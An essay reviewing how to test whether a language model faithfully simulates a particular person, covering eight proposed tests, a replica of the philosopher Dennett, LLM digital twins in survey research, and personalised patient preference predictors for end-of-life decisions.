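People credit close friends with understanding them without inspecting their brains, but a language model should have to meet a higher standard. A friend of twenty years has usually passed a wider range of tests than any simulated person has, including quarrels, bad news and decisions about money. Friends also haven't read the opinions of millions of strangers, so when a friend correctly predicts how Denise will take some news, the likeliest explanation is that the friend knows Denise. A language model's correct prediction could well come from information about people like Denise, and researchers would have to rule that out.

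The rival view can also be too strict. Block imagines Martians who act as people do but process information differently, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He rules out only certain kinds of process as sources of intelligent behaviour, such as searching a list of stored conversations. A similar restriction makes sense for simulated people. A model of Denise needn't encode rent and wages as her brain does, but something in it has to link them. If she learned that her employer owned half the flats in town, the model's predictions about both subjects should change.

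Evidence about how a model works is valuable because nobody can test the model in every situation, and the evidence helps people judge how far to trust it in the untested ones. If two models would give identical answers in every possible situation, it is hard to see what practical difference their inner workings could make.

### Eight tests and the explanations they exclude

Anyone who claims that a model is deeply aligned with a person therefore has to rule out simpler explanations for the model's success. The tests below are roughly in order of difficulty.

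| Test | Result that would pass | Cheaper explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean | Predicted deviations follow the person's real deviations, in the right direction and of about the right size | The model knows how most people answer |
| Identity shuffle | Predictions get clearly worse when the model has the profile of someone else with the same demographics and politics | The model knows how that type of person answers |
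| New topics | The model recovers much of the person-by-item signal on subjects that neither the profile nor the training data covers | The model fills gaps between similar questions |
| Reversed cues | When a value and its usual surface feature point to different options, the model chooses as the person does | The model continues a superficial pattern |
| Changes of mind | The model predicts whether, in which direction and how far the person moves, better than by repeating the old answer | The model copies the starting position |
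| Costly choices | The model predicts which people give, risk or pay more | The model reproduces how people describe themselves |
| Similarity judgements | The model matches the person's departures from the average similarity of each pair | The model has learned the average person's concepts |
| Internal evidence | Altering the encoding of one of the person's values changes the predictions on every subject where it matters to them, and few others | The model uses a separate association for each subject |

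In the identity shuffle, the best substitute for Denise's profile would be the profile of another Democratic bus driver in her fifties who rents out a room.

Ashkinaze and colleagues used invented users in the reversed-cue test, but testing a model's fidelity to a particular person requires giving the reversed options to both the person and the model and comparing their choices.

For most of the tests, the natural benchmark is again the person's own consistency. A model that falls short of it can still partly succeed, but researchers should report the shortfall for each person, because a simulation that works for most people is not aligned with those for whom it fails badly.

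A single simulation would also have to pass all the tests with the same people. If one system predicts survey answers, another predicts generosity and a third predicts changes of mind, that doesn't show that any one system can predict all three.

Internal evidence should be treated differently from the rest because a negative result would prove little. Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that seems to encode Denise's resentment of people who hold power over others. Weakening it should change the model's predictions about rent, wages and medical bills, but not those about bus lanes and gardening. Weakening a random direction by the same amount should not do this. If the test succeeds, that would be a reason to trust the model on related subjects that nobody had tested. If it fails, the model might still encode the resentment in a form the researchers hadn't thought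 to look for.

The first seven tests use only a model's output, so they apply equally to prompting and fine-tuning, although the controls differ. To shuffle identities, researchers swap the profiles in the prompts or the adapters trained on each person. To check that a topic is new, they search the profile or the training data, which is usually much larger. A model trained on other people's answers to the same questions may do well on the first two tests and still fail on new topics, so the third test matters most for that kind of training. The internal test is simpler with prompting, because researchers can compare the same model with and without the profile. After fine-tuning, they have to check their probes again.

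### People who waver and people who change

If Denise supports the cap in March and opposes it in May for no reason she can name, a model of her should give both answers some probability, and shouldn't have to match either one exactly. It should also be uncertain about the same things she is. If Denise wavers on zoning but never on evictions, a model whose answers vary equally on both is wrong about her, even if its answers are as consistent overall as hers.

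An earlier report on the Dennett project shows how a model's inconsistency can differ from the person's. In *How far can we get in creating a digital replica of a philosopher?*, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) asked their fine-tuned GPT-3 four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could have phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. Dennett thought the concept of phenomenal consciousness was misleading, so a good answer could have allowed for conscious machines while objecting to the phrase. None of the four did this, and scoring them as yes or no would not have shown that. The answers disagreed because of the model's random sampling, not because Dennett was undecided.

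People who really have changed pose a harder problem. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, returns to the question about robots with beliefs, on which more experts chose the model's answer than Dennett's own. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett was known for the view that having beliefs is just a matter of behaving in ways one can predict well by assuming beliefs, desires and rationality, and he explicitly included chess machines. By the end of his career he was much more sceptical about AI, but those later writings made up a small part of his work. The experts avoided his real answer because it conflicted with the position he had held for most of his life.

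Schwitzgebel suggests that the model's answer was arguably more faithful to Dennett's body of work than Dennett's own. On this account, a replica is a snapshot of a person or an average over time. Schwitzgebel also reports an argument by Bhavya Sharma, a student who built a replica of him, that replicas have to trade fidelity against novelty. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote the person, while a very inventive one would lose what was distinctive about them, like a restaurant guide that picks places at random instead of recommending a diner's usual ones.

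The model's answer was a good guide to the views in Dennett's best-known books but a wrong prediction of what he would say when asked. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the model was supposed to match, so a definition of deep alignment has to specify the time at which the model should match the person. This example is only one question out of ten, and Schwitzgebel picked it out because the result was surprising.

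A reader of the essay proposed training more heavily on recent writings, which might have helped, but Schwitzgebel warns that relying too much on a small set of texts can make the output strange or unstable. A more ambitious test would give a model of the younger Dennett the later arguments and events and check whether its answers changed as his views did. Another reader, Aaron Zimmerman, suggested that this would require self-questioning, because Dennett had changed his view by thinking further. A model that passed would have captured something about how Dennett reasoned as well as what he concluded.

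### Replacing some of the people in a survey

How many of the eight tests matter depends on what the simulated person is for. Survey research may need only a few. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) defines "statistical substitutability" as how much a model's predictions reduce the number of people researchers must question to reach a valid conclusion about a particular human quantity.

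The method they use never treats a prediction as a real answer. Researchers question $n$ people, have the model predict the answers of those people and of $N$ others, and combine the results:

$$\hat{\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda\hat{Y}_i}_{\text{people with predictions only}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j-\lambda\hat{Y}_j\right)}_{\text{people who also answered}}$$

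Here $Y$ is a real answer, $\hat{Y}$ is a prediction, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the predictions for the extra people average 70. If the people who answered scored on average 12 points lower than the model predicted for them, the estimate is $70 - 12 = 58$, so a constant error in the predictions cancels out.

What reduces the need for human answers is the correlation $\rho$ between predictions and answers across people. The largest possible reduction in variance is

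$$\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}$$

With a correlation of 0.2 and an unlimited supply of predictions, a study would need 4% fewer participants, or 960 instead of 1,000. A team that wanted 1,000 participants but recruited only 900 would need a correlation of about 0.32 to make up the difference.

Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 experimental comparisons from Twin-2K-500, using predictions that GPT-4.1-mini made from full profiles. After they subtracted the average for each experimental condition, the median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260. The predictions failed to make up for a sample 10% smaller than the original in all 500 repeated draws for every comparison.

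Average effects were a poor guide to how well the simulations matched individuals. In an experiment on how framing affects choices, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for real participants and 0.94 for simulated ones, but the individual-level correlation was only 0.003. In the comparison with the highest correlation, the simulated effect went in the wrong direction.

They also tried the subject of how much Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's prejudice, where a basic fact about each person should help. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation of six models, at 0.222. In the best case, the reduction in variance was 6.9%. Richer profiles did not consistently bring the averages closer to those of real people.

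Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's resemblance to people is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing how much human data researchers need to collect. A model whose predictions are always 12 points too high, and which captures nothing about people's reasons for their answers, would be useful for this purpose if it reliably predicted who answers higher than whom.

### Speaking for a patient who cannot

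A survey team could subtract a model's constant error, but the same error might decide whether a patient lives. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman who suffers a severe brain injury after her heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about what she would have wanted.

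In many countries, the family is supposed to make a "substituted judgement", choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into the counterfactual question of what the patient would have decided and the normative claim that others should follow that decision. A model could help only with the counterfactual question.

According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), even close relatives' predictions of a patient's wishes are rarely more than 68% accurate. Researchers had therefore proposed predicting them from the survey answers of people with similar demographics. Critics objected that this might reveal what most women like a patient S want, but that respecting S requires relying on her own values and reasons.

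Earp and colleagues responded by proposing the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on material from the patient, which could include emails, health records, answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, and choices that pit one value against another. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to make the decision (such as how much say the family should have), and how certain and strong those preferences were.

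#### Whether the prediction needs the patient's reasons

Some critics argue that respecting a patient requires understanding the reasoning behind their wishes, which a P4 could not do. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather in a coma would want treatment, even if nobody knows exactly why. They add that a P4 could offer reasons for people to check. For example, it might cite an old email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive in the condition of a friend's father, who could no longer speak after a stroke.

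Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, sets two separate criteria. Accuracy means matching what the patient would have chosen. Justification means basing the prediction on the patient's own expressed values, not on correlations in the population. Marchegiani then presents a dilemma:

- If the patient's records contain relevant evidence, the family should read it directly. Fine-tuning loses the date of a remark, whom the patient was talking to and whether it was a joke.
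- If the records contain no such evidence, the model fills the gap from general patterns and may still sound like the patient, which could mislead a distressed family.

Marchegiani proposes a system that retrieves a patient's statements word for word, with their dates and context, and sorts them into those for and against a treatment. The patient's family and doctors would then interpret them.

The dilemma is somewhat too simple, because evidence about a person can consist of hundreds of small hints that no relative would have time to combine. Park and colleagues found that interviews improved predictions even on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor implied. But nobody knows whether that improvement came from the person's own values or from a finer stereotype, which the justification criterion is meant to settle. Until tests can separate the two, a predictor that also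 shows the family the person's original statements seems safer than one that gives only an answer.

#### What later tests have measured

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a first working predictor of whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped, built with conventional machine learning on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Versions based on demographics, on likely health-record data and on richer personal information all predicted better than the participants' partners, reaching up to 70.6% accuracy. That is useful for a family with nothing else to go on, but accuracy alone isn't evidence that a model captures anything specific to the individual.

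Language models have reached similar accuracy. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments from a sample of earlier choices with about 70% accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. However, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the 70% figure came from data with homogeneous preferences, so it remained unclear whether such models could predict choices that differ from person to person.

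*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore's medical school, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. If participants see the system's recommendation before they decide, their agreement is weaker evidence than a blind prediction.

None of these results comes from patients who had lost the ability to decide, and predictions for such patients usually can't be checked directly. If treatment stops and the patient dies, nobody can ask whether the decision was right. If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed them. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases and on patients who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could record those patients' wishes shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, again after they recover.

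Proponents of a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) wrote in 2024 that it would only need to be somewhat more accurate than relatives at predicting which treatment a patient would want. After critics pointed to the costs and to the risk of overruling families, they conceded that the case for using a P4 is strongest if it is substantially more accurate than relatives. They also argue that a less accurate P4 could help patients who have no family.

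Of the eight tests, reversed cues and changes of mind matter especially here. If S had turned down several treatments, the reason might have been a wish for independence, a fear of hospitals or the cost, and each would imply something different about whether S would want a feeding tube. Health records may not show which reason applied. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on those records could mistake distrust of doctors for a wish for every possible treatment.

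Earp and colleagues discuss a proposal that avoids much of the problem by having the model draft an advance directive while the person can still read and correct it.
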